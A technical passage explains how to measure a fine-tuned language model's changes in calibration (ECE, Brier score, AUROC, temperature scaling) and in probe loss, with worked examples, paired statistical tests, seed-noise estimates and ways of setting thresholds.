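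The last method is to ask the model for a number, such as the probability that its answer is right. It works with any model that can follow the request, even through an interface that returns only text. However, small models tend to give the same number almost every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 87% to 97% of the confidence ratings were at the top of the scale. When ten worded categories replaced the number, most models' accuracy fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%. The confidence request had disrupted the answers, so it is worth measuring accuracy with and without it.

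A model's stated confidence may also depend little on whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang gave the models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. The correct answer received 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and rewriting a correct answer in another accepted form could change the confidence by more than that. Fine-tuning can make the scale even coarser. The tuned Gemma model stated only 5% or 95%.

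### The overconfidence gap and expected calibration error

With a confidence $c_i$ for each of $N$ answers, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the simplest measure is the overconfidence gap:

$$\mathrm{OG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, define their calibration measure separately for each limit on how much a model may reason before answering. Both parts of the formula can change with the length of the reasoning, so the original and fine-tuned models need the same limit.

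The gap is easier to interpret alongside the mean confidence and accuracy used to calculate it. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that has extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.897 to 0.972, and its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the gap fell from 0.587 to 0.481. The paper's table shows higher confidence and a narrower gap in all eight comparisons, although the paper describes such training as widening the gap.

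Overconfidence on some answers can also cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this by sorting the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and mean confidence.

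Consider 1,000 questions, with the answers in three groups of equal confidence.

| | Answers | Confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 0.40 | 42% | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 |
| | 300 | 0.65 | 63% | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 |
| | 400 | 0.90 | 88% | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |
| After | 100 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| | 200 | 0.70 | 55% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| | 700 | 0.95 | 73% | 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.154 |

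Accuracy barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.1%, but ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.194. Before fine-tuning, the overconfidence gap was only 0.008 because the reference model was slightly underconfident in the lowest bin. After fine-tuning, the gap equaled the ECE because no bin was underconfident.

### Bins and small samples

Real confidences rarely fall into three groups, so the evaluator has to choose the bins. Ten bins of equal width are a common default. Errors can still cancel inside a bin. If half of a bin's answers have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have 0.88 and are right 80% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer answers, so their accuracy estimates are less certain.

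With bins of equal width, most confidences may fall into the top bin after fine-tuning. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, but their boundaries differ between the original and fine-tuned models. The choice of bins matters less than the prompt, at least in Kim and Kang's experiments. Other ways of estimating ECE changed their comparison of stated and token confidence by 0.027 or less on average, while changing the prompt changed it by 0.287.

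A more serious problem is that ECE is too high in small samples. Each bin contributes the absolute size of its gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of $n$ answers from a perfectly calibrated model, of which a share $a$ should be right, the expected gap from chance alone is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

With $a$ at 0.7 and ten equally full bins, the model would have an ECE of a little over 0.11 on 100 questions, 0.037 on 1,000 and 0.012 on 10,000, although its true calibration error is zero. In the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model with the reference model's confidences would have an ECE of about 0.018. The reference model's 0.020 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, but the tuned model's 0.194 is far too large to be due to chance.

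Using the same questions and bins for both models removes only some of this bias from the comparison. If fine-tuning pushes most answers into one bin, the bias shrinks, because that bin has less random error than ten thinly filled ones. A simulation shows how much bias to allow for in each model. It randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and wrong otherwise, then recalculates the ECE and repeats this a few hundred times. The average is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would show.

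### The Brier score

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A model that always gives its own average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use that confidence to pick out the wrong answers. The Brier score penalises this. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

If all the answers in a bin share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms, where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy:

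$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

The calibration term resembles ECE with squares in place of absolute values. The discrimination term is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. The decomposition is approximate when confidences vary within a bin.

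In the example, the Brier score rises from 0.186 to 0.251. Of that increase, 0.039 comes from higher calibration error, 0.024 from lost discrimination, and 0.002 from the small fall in accuracy. The tuned model would score better, at 0.224, if it always gave its average accuracy as its confidence.

### Ranking measures

Discrimination can also be measured directly, by checking whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does this with pairs. If $C^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $C^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then, in the form given in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026),

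$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged.

Half credit for ties can make a nearly useless confidence look only somewhat weak. Zhang, Peng and colleagues therefore use strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which gives ties no credit:

$$\mathrm{SPR} = P(C^+ > C^-)$$

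In their tests of Qwen3-8B on tool use, in which a model has to call outside software correctly, self-distillation raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6% and left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.324 before and 0.321 after. A team that tracked only those two metrics would have reported a small improvement and missed the fall in SPR from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's mean confidence was 0.996, so nearly all its answers had the same confidence, whether right or wrong.

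| Worked example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| Mean confidence | 0.675 | 0.855 |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.194 |
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.614 |
| SPR | 0.600 | 0.372 |

Some papers use a name like AUROC for the strict version. The formula for "AUC" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives ties no credit, although the paper describes 0.5 as chance level. The tuned model in the example ranks its answers better than chance, but it has so many ties that it would score 0.372 by that formula, which would look worse than chance.

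Ranking measures such as AUROC can miss overconfidence, since a model can rank its answers perfectly while being far too sure of all of them. They can also depend on very few answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but the ranking depended on the 3% to 13% of answers whose confidence was below the ceiling. Counting the answers that share the most common confidence value helps in judging an AUROC.

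### Fitting a temperature

Once ECE has risen, a team can find out whether fine-tuning stretched all the confidences in the same way or changed their order. The test is to divide the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature $T$, before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j \in O} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and a temperature below 1 makes it more confident. The option with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The script tries a range of temperatures on half of the questions and keeps the one that gives the correct options the lowest average negative log-probability. It then recalculates ECE and AUROC on the other half.

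The example can be worked by hand if each answer counts as a simple prediction of right or wrong, with the confidence $c$ becoming

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}$$

The best temperature for the tuned model is 2.99, compared with 1.12 for the reference model. Scaling by 2.99 changes the confidences of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.50, 0.57 and 0.73. ECE drops from 0.194 to about 0.015, so one uniform correction removes nearly all of the calibration error. AUROC stays at 0.614, well below the original 0.734, and the Brier score recovers only to 0.213. Most of the lost discrimination is in the top group, where no temperature can separate the 511 right answers from the 189 wrong ones because they all have the same confidence.

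If ECE had recovered and AUROC had never fallen, fine-tuning would only have rescaled the model's confidence. If ECE had stayed high at the best temperature, some groups of answers would probably have shifted more than others, and fitting a temperature for each subject would help find those groups.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change the ranking by confidence of answers to different questions. Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.60 against a single rival at 0.40, and another has 0.62 with the remainder spread evenly over three rivals. At a temperature of 2, the first drops to 0.55 and the second to 0.42, which reverses their order. AUROC should therefore be calculated both before and after scaling.

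The temperature also has to be fitted on the answers. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single temperature to all the response tokens in a set of general instructions and tested it on question sets. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270, although for the 13-billion-parameter version on the trivia set TriviaQA it fell from 0.150 to 0.065. The researchers explain that tokens containing answers or facts make up a small part of ordinary text, so the other tokens largely determine the temperature. If a temperature fitted this way barely improves calibration, that is poor evidence that fine-tuning reordered the answers. A second network that chose a separate temperature for each token reduced the MMLU figure to 0.125, but it was also trained with a different objective, so the improvement cannot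 be attributed to varying the temperature alone.

### How twelve confidence scores respond to fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether confidence scores still work after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tuned six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen2.5-14B, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They calculated 12 scores for each combination of model and task, giving 216 configurations. Six scores used token or sequence probabilities, three compared outputs sampled with parts of the network randomly switched off, and three combined the two approaches.

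The study calls its outcome calibration but measures ranking, because translations have degrees of quality and ECE needs answers that are right or wrong. Its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), discards outputs from the least confident upwards and tracks the average quality of the remainder. With $A$ for the area under the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

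so 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ordering. PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 configurations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 falls and 47 rises were statistically significant.

The even split between falls and rises is unreliable evidence of whether fine-tuning damages or improves confidence scores. Several of the scores measure uncertainty, so a higher value means less confidence, and the study did not reverse their sign. An example comes from its later test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Between the first epoch and the end of training, BART's AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.639 with average token probability and fell from 0.454 to 0.330 with average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The study counts the fall as a deterioration, but with the sign reversed it is an improvement from 0.546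 to 0.670. The 90 significant changes still show that fine-tuning often alters how well a score ranks outputs.

The starting point also matters, because an untuned base model often isn't attempting the task and its confidence may mean little. The researchers also compared the first epoch with the end of training. Between those points, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 configurations, but only two of the falls were significant. Much of the large change from before to after fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning to do the task at all.

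Changes from one epoch to the next could still be large. In a separate ten-epoch run, the biggest fall in PRR between consecutive epochs was 0.290. One score with the correct sign, based on how far the most probable output outranks a less probable one, fell by 0.279 for Qwen on translation, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across three runs. These are the worst of many comparisons, and a typical epoch changes much less. Still, neighbouring checkpoints may behave differently, which is a good reason to measure the one the team will deploy. The amount of training data also made a significant difference in 31 configurations, or 13 when every run had the same number of training steps.

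Average token probability tended to rise during training whether or not the outputs improved. With Llama 3.1-8B on reading questions, 51% of the test answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while 12% lost confidence but gained quality. The study also reports that scores based on agreement between samples tend to become underconfident. That finding is doubtful if the unreversed sign carried over to this analysis, because closer agreement would then have counted as a loss of confidence.

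## Setting baselines and deciding how large a change counts

Each probe produces one score for the reference model and one for the tuned model. The difference between them reflects the new data, the training recipe, the random seed and the particular documents or questions in the probe. Scoring a few more models helps separate these effects, and statistical tests can show whether a change is larger than chance would produce. Neither method determines how large a change is acceptable, so the team has to choose that threshold.

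### What each comparison isolates

Suppose a team fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on customer emails and then scores six models on the same web pages. The figures are invented.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 2.300 | −0.120 |
| Reference model (instruction-tuned) | 2.420 | 0 |
| Control run: same recipe, neutral data | 2.428 | +0.008 |
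| Tuned model, halfway through training | 2.423 | +0.003 |
| Tuned model, end of training | 2.432 | +0.012 |
| Deliberately damaged model | 2.600 | +0.180 |

The run caused a total change of 0.012 nats, measured against the reference model. The change from the base model is 0.132 nats, but 0.120 of that was there before the team began. Most of that earlier rise probably came from intended training in chat replies, and counting it as damage would hide the effect of the emails. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study of forgetting in seven instruction-tuned models, accordingly measures every change from the instruction-tuned starting point.

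The base model is still a useful comparison when a model goes through several stages of training. Five stages that each raise the loss by 0.015 nats would all stay under a per-stage limit of 0.02, but together they would add 0.075. If the team records the change at every stage, it can see how much of the total came from stages that were meant to change the model's style.

Using the wrong reference model can reverse the result. An early draft of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which tuned several models to reason in Greek, reported that one of them had improved on commonsense questions from 63.2 to 75.8. But 63.2 was the score of another developer's model. The tuned model had scored 82.4 before tuning, so its score had actually fallen by 6.6 points.

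The halfway checkpoint shows when the change began. In the table, three-quarters of the rise came in the second half of training. If the model had already stopped improving on emails by the halfway point, the team could deploy the earlier checkpoint.

A control run repeats the fine-tuning with the same learning rate, number of steps, batch size and template, but on neutral data. Here it reproduces 0.008 of the 0.012 nat rise, so most of the rise comes from the training settings, and lowering the learning rate would probably help more than changing the emails. The most neutral data are the reference model's own sampled answers to general prompts, because training on them reinforces what the model already does. Instruction data written by another model would also teach it that model's style.

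*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses two controls of this kind. A model trained on 15,607 examples selected for the structure of their reasoning had an average accuracy of 69.5%. Training on the same number of examples drawn at random gave 69.0%, so the selection made almost no difference. In a later stage, reinforcement learning cut the share of replies without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%. A control run with random rewards showed no such improvement, which rules out extra training alone as the cause.

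A control run has to differ from the real one in only one respect. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, compared training only the LoRA weights with the largest gradients to training weights chosen at random. LoRA's added matrices come in pairs, multiplied together as $BA$. $B$ starts at zero and the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, so every weight in $A$ starts with a gradient of zero. The gradient method therefore chose only from $B$, while the random method chose from both matrices. The loss on earlier tasks rose by about the same amount with the gradient method (0.437) and the random method (0.428), but this mismatch had hidden a large difference. When both methods chose the same number of weights from $B$, the loss rose by 0.449 with the gradient method and 0.294 with the random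 method.

The deliberately damaged model tests whether the probe can detect damage. A team can make one by training the reference model for too long, or on data known to cause harm, such as the contract clauses that ruined the mathematical performance of two models in experiments by Tang, Wang and colleagues. If the damaged model's task scores collapse but its probe readings barely change, then stable readings in the real run are no reassurance. Testing several degrees of damage is better than testing one, because almost any probe can detect severe damage.

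The opposite check is to score the reference model twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran both checks in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, which develops tests for compressed models. They reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four times, once with the identical command and three times with different software or hardware, none of which should have changed its answers. Rounding differences still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks from right to wrong or back. The tests flagged none of these reruns, but they did flag a pruned model and all three models compressed to 4 bits. The researchers didn't test fine-tuned models, but the same checks apply.

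### Paired differences on the same documents

Some documents are hard for any model to predict and others are easy, so loss usually varies much more between documents than between two versions of one model. Subtracting the losses document by document removes most of that variation. If $\ell_i$ is the loss per token on document $i$,

$$d_i = \ell_i^{\text{tuned}} - \ell_i^{\text{reference}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

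where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences and SE is the standard error of their mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, and it works just as well for documents.

Say the team scores 2,000 documents of equal length, and the differences have a mean of 0.012 nats and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is

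$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.0034$$

and the 95% interval is $0.012 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0034$, or about 0.005 to 0.019. It excludes zero, so the rise is unlikely to be an accident of which documents the team chose. Without pairing, the answer would be different. If the losses themselves have a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents, the unpaired standard error is 0.016 and the interval runs from −0.019 to 0.043.

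Before running the probe, the team can calculate the smallest rise it is likely to detect:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} \approx 0.009$$

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a true rise of this size, at 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% as a common minimum. Because $\delta$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents, detecting a rise of 0.005 nats would take about 7,100 documents.

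Few evaluations report the smallest difference between two models that they can detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, reports values ranging from 0.008 on one benchmark to 0.087 on another. A fall of 0.03 would be detectable on the first but not on the second.

The unit of analysis has to be the document, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and style. The 2,000 documents might contain two million tokens, and treating each token as a separate observation would make the result look far more precise than it is. Miller found the same problem in DROP, which has several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. Related documents, such as pages from one website or translations of one text, can also form a group.

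The formula gives every document equal weight. If documents differ in length, a team that wants the average over all tokens can use the bootstrap instead. The script draws 2,000 whole documents at random from the probe set, allowing repeats. It adds up their loss differences and divides by the total tokens in that draw, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

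### Noise between training runs

The interval of 0.005 to 0.019 applies to one tuned model. It doesn't include the variation from retraining with another seed, which would change the data order and the initial LoRA weights.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much the training seed can affect results. The researchers trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and its average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the extra runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. In the low-scoring run, 41% of replies lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop came from the format. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and that detecting 3.2 points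 would take about 40.

Other measurements varied little across the same three runs. The models reasoned in Greek every time, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A team therefore can't use the noise in accuracy to estimate the noise in perplexity or calibration.

The seed can also determine whether a run fails outright. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. One seed showed no loss of accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed, so an average would not describe any of the three runs. In other cases, the seed affects only the size of the effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case, but in the most variable case the harmfulness score could fall between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

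Sun and colleagues measured this noise in the loss on earlier tasks. Over seven seeds, the loss rose by 0.231 to 0.352 with random choice and by 0.387 to 0.491 with the gradient method. The ranges don't overlap, so it is fairly certain that the loss rises more with the gradient method, but how much more is uncertain because the difference between individual pairs of runs varied from 0.035 to 0.261.

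Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model, including its sampled answers and its training seed. Repeating a run on the same questions can't reveal data noise, however many seeds the team uses. If the average rise comes from $k$ runs, all scored on the same $n$ documents, the combined standard error is roughly

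$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose this is 0.006 nats in the worked example. With a single run, the total standard error is 0.0069 and the interval is −0.001 to 0.025, which includes zero. The team can still say that this particular model predicts the probe text worse than the reference model did, but not that its recipe generally causes forgetting. If five runs had the same average rise, the interval would be about 0.004 to 0.020.

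The single-run interval on documents is therefore enough to decide whether to deploy a finished model. Comparing recipes takes several runs, as does showing that the emails caused the difference between the tuned model and the control run (0.004 nats in the invented table).

Run-to-run noise can also be estimated by comparing successive checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than repeating the run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also fluctuated more over the last checkpoints of a single run, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

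This shortcut needs care in fine-tuning. The probe loss may still be climbing at the end of a short run, so the script has to subtract the trend before measuring the fluctuations. The checkpoints also share one seed, so their fluctuations don't measure how much results vary between seeds. In the Greek experiment, the two good runs might have looked steady to the end, even though a third seed scored 8 points lower.

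### Many domains at once

A team that tests 20 domains separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Confident in a Confidence Score* applied this correction to its 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score.

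Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine several tasks into one decision. The pooled test treats all the questions as one large set and is best at detecting small losses spread over many tasks. The maximum-drop test takes the task with the largest fall relative to its noise and uses simulation to estimate how large the worst fall would be by chance. It works best when only one task has suffered, such as when fine-tuning damages only Greek. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the tasks' p-values, is a compromise between the two. Raising an alarm when any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5% keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 15%, and in simulations the rate was usually lower still.

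The simulation in the maximum-drop test uses right and wrong answers, but the researchers also provide a permutation version for continuous scores. For loss, the script can randomly swap the "tuned" and "reference" labels on each document, record the largest standardised rise in any domain, and repeat this many times.

### Accuracy and ECE

When answers are marked right or wrong, only the questions whose mark changed give evidence about which model is better. If the two models are equally good, each change is as likely to be from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the one-sided form of McNemar's test that Kübler and colleagues use computes the probability of getting $b$ or more heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin.

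Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by two points. The p-value is about 0.03 if 60 answers got worse and 40 got better, but about 0.09 if 110 got worse and 90 got better. A fixed limit on the fall in accuracy would give the same result in both cases.

Repeated checks can leave out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama model ten times with some randomness in its answers and found 5,604 such questions among the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Dropping them removed almost half of the questions but kept most of those whose results changed in compressed models. A fine-tuned model may change in less predictable places, so running the full set before deployment is safer.

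Perplexity and option probabilities don't have the noise that comes from sampling answers, which is one reason they can detect small changes with little compute. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many sampled answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

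The overconfidence gap and the Brier score are averages over questions, so the paired formula works for them too. ECE is not an average over questions, because it takes absolute values after averaging within bins. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for complicated estimators, and ECE is one of these. The script draws the same random set of questions for both models, recalculates each model's ECE on that set, and subtracts. It repeats this a few thousand times to get the interval.

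In the example from the previous section, ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.194 on 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.174. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the interval for this difference would run from about 0.13 to 0.20. It is centered slightly below 0.174 because resampling adds chance error, which inflates the reference model's small ECE more than the tuned model's large one. Differences of only a few hundredths still need the correction for small-sample bias described earlier.

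### Detectable changes and important ones

Statistical significance can't serve as the threshold because it depends on sample size. A probe with 200,000 documents could detect a rise of 0.001 nats, which no user is likely to notice, while one with 50 questions could miss a serious loss. It is better to choose the largest acceptable change before looking at the results, then compare the whole confidence interval with it.

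With an interval of 0.005 to 0.019 nats, the model passes if the limit is 0.02, because the rise is real but acceptably small. It fails if the limit is 0.003. A limit of 0.01 falls inside the interval, so the team needs more documents before it can decide. Sun and colleagues used this method to check whether random choice reduced accuracy, with a limit of 4 percentage points set in advance. The difference in accuracy wasn't significant, but its interval extended to 4.8 points, so they didn't claim that the two methods were equally good.

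The simplest way to choose a limit is a fixed percentage. Thede and colleagues grade each relative change from the starting model on a five-step scale:

| Relative change | Grade |
|---|---|
| Better than −1% | None |
| −1% to −5% | Minor |
| −5% to −10% | Moderate |
| −10% to −20% | Major |
| Worse than −20% | Catastrophic |

They introduced the grades to make the results easier to read and used the exact changes in their analysis, so the boundaries are a convention. The grades also ignore noise. Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.3 points on HumanEval after fine-tuning on DROP, or seven problems out of 164. This relative fall of 7.7% counts as moderate, but the drop is smaller than the 8 points that Wang estimates a paired comparison needs. The scale suits ECE even less, because a change from 0.020 to 0.030 is a 50% increase but could easily be chance.

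Kübler and colleagues tested two fixed rules from earlier work, which raise an alarm if accuracy falls by more than 2 points or if at least 5% of answers switch between right and wrong. One compressed Llama model lost 0.79 points, a fall too consistent to be chance ($p \approx 0.00002$), but didn't trigger the first rule. Another triggered the second rule because 8.7% of its answers switched, although its accuracy hadn't fallen. The study validates the researchers' tests as detectors of real accuracy loss but doesn't show how much loss is acceptable.

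A limit based on seed noise adapts to the probe. For example, the team could raise an alarm when the tuned model's loss is more than two standard deviations above the average of several control runs. The multiple of two is conventional, and the estimate of the noise is often poor. In the Greek study, three seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. This kind of limit identifies unusual runs, which aren't necessarily harmful. It also becomes more lenient as the recipe gets less reliable, because a recipe that sometimes collapses has a large standard deviation.

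Marek and colleagues express a rise in loss as lost pretraining. In their terms, a compute multiplier of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts pretraining text as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. The conversion needs a curve of loss against pretraining tokens $D$ for a model of that size, often of the form

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve. If $R = B/D^{\beta}$ is the part of the reference model's loss that more data could still remove, a rise of $\Delta L$ corresponds to a multiplier of

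$$m = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta L}{R}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ and $R = 0.2$ nats, the rise of 0.012 gives a multiplier of 0.82, equivalent to losing 18% of the pretraining tokens. If longer training had reduced $R$ to 0.05, the same rise would be equivalent to losing about half of the tokens, because late in pretraining even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of data.

This makes small changes easier to appreciate, but Marek and colleagues use it to compare runs and don't propose a limit. Most teams also don't have the curve. Some open models come with checkpoints from during pretraining, but using these instead biases the result. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the final model, so an earlier checkpoint is worse than a model whose training was planned to finish at that point. Matching the tuned model to that checkpoint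 understates the damage. Like any average, the multiplier can also hide damage to a single language.

The remaining option is to fit the threshold to measured drops in task scores. The team fine-tunes the reference model perhaps 30 times, varying the data, learning rate and number of epochs, and records the rise in probe loss and the change in the task scores that matter to it. It uses 20 of the runs to find the loss rise above which task scores fall by more than the acceptable amount, and the other ten to measure how often that threshold misses real damage or raises a false alarm. Runs on the same dataset should all go into the same group, since otherwise the check would only show that the threshold works on familiar data.

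Fitting takes the most resources of the four methods, but it is the only one that tests the threshold against the harm it is supposed to predict. The fitted threshold holds only for the reference model, probe text and range of fine-tuning data used to fit it. A team without the resources for fitting can use the seed-noise limit to decide when to run task tests, and use the task scores to decide whether to deploy.

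## What a change in perplexity or divergence says about lost capability

A threshold fitted to task scores is useful only if the probe's results and the scores are correlated. Some reasons the correlation can fail follow from the definition of loss and apply to any model. Others have to be tested by experiment, and studies comparing divergence with benchmark results disagree about how closely the two are related.

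### What a rise in loss measures

Say that some source, such as the people who write web pages, produces the probe text, and that $s(v)$ is the probability that its next token is $v$. As before, $p$ is the reference model's distribution and $q$ is the tuned model's. The reference model's expected loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_v s(v)\ln p(v) = H(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,p)$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The tuned model's loss contains the same entropy, so it cancels out of the difference:

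$$\Delta L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,p)$$

The change in loss therefore compares each model's distance from the source. It doesn't measure the distance between the two models, which can be large even when $\Delta L$ is zero. The exception, as noted earlier, is text that the reference model generated itself. There $s = p$, the last term is zero, and

$$\Delta L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

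*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to describe supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the loss on example answers amounts to lowering the model's divergence from the distribution that produced those answers.

Suppose only two tokens, "colour" and "color", are possible at some point in a text. The source uses each half the time, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows three possible tuned models.

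| Tuned model's probabilities | Change in loss on the source's text | Change in loss on the reference model's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | +0.832 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.223 | +0.193 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.288 | +0.044 |

The model with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 reverses the reference model's preference but is exactly as far from the source, so its loss on the source's text stays at 0.916. On text from the reference model, where 80% of the tokens are "colour", the loss rises from 0.500 to 1.332. The model with equal probabilities predicts the source's text better than the reference model does, and its loss rises only on the reference model's text.

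The loss can still fall by chance on a small sample of generated text, as it would for the model with 0.2 and 0.8 if the sample contained only "color". Calculating the KL divergence from both models' full distributions at every position removes this source of noise. It also works on outside text, because the divergence at each position is never negative, so a gain in one passage can't cancel a loss in another.

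The two kinds of text need separate limits. If fine-tuning moves the reference model's probability from 0.80 to 0.81, the loss rises by 0.019 nats on the source's text but by only 0.0003 on the reference model's text. For small changes in probability, divergence grows with the square of the change, while the loss on the source's text usually rises or falls in proportion to it.

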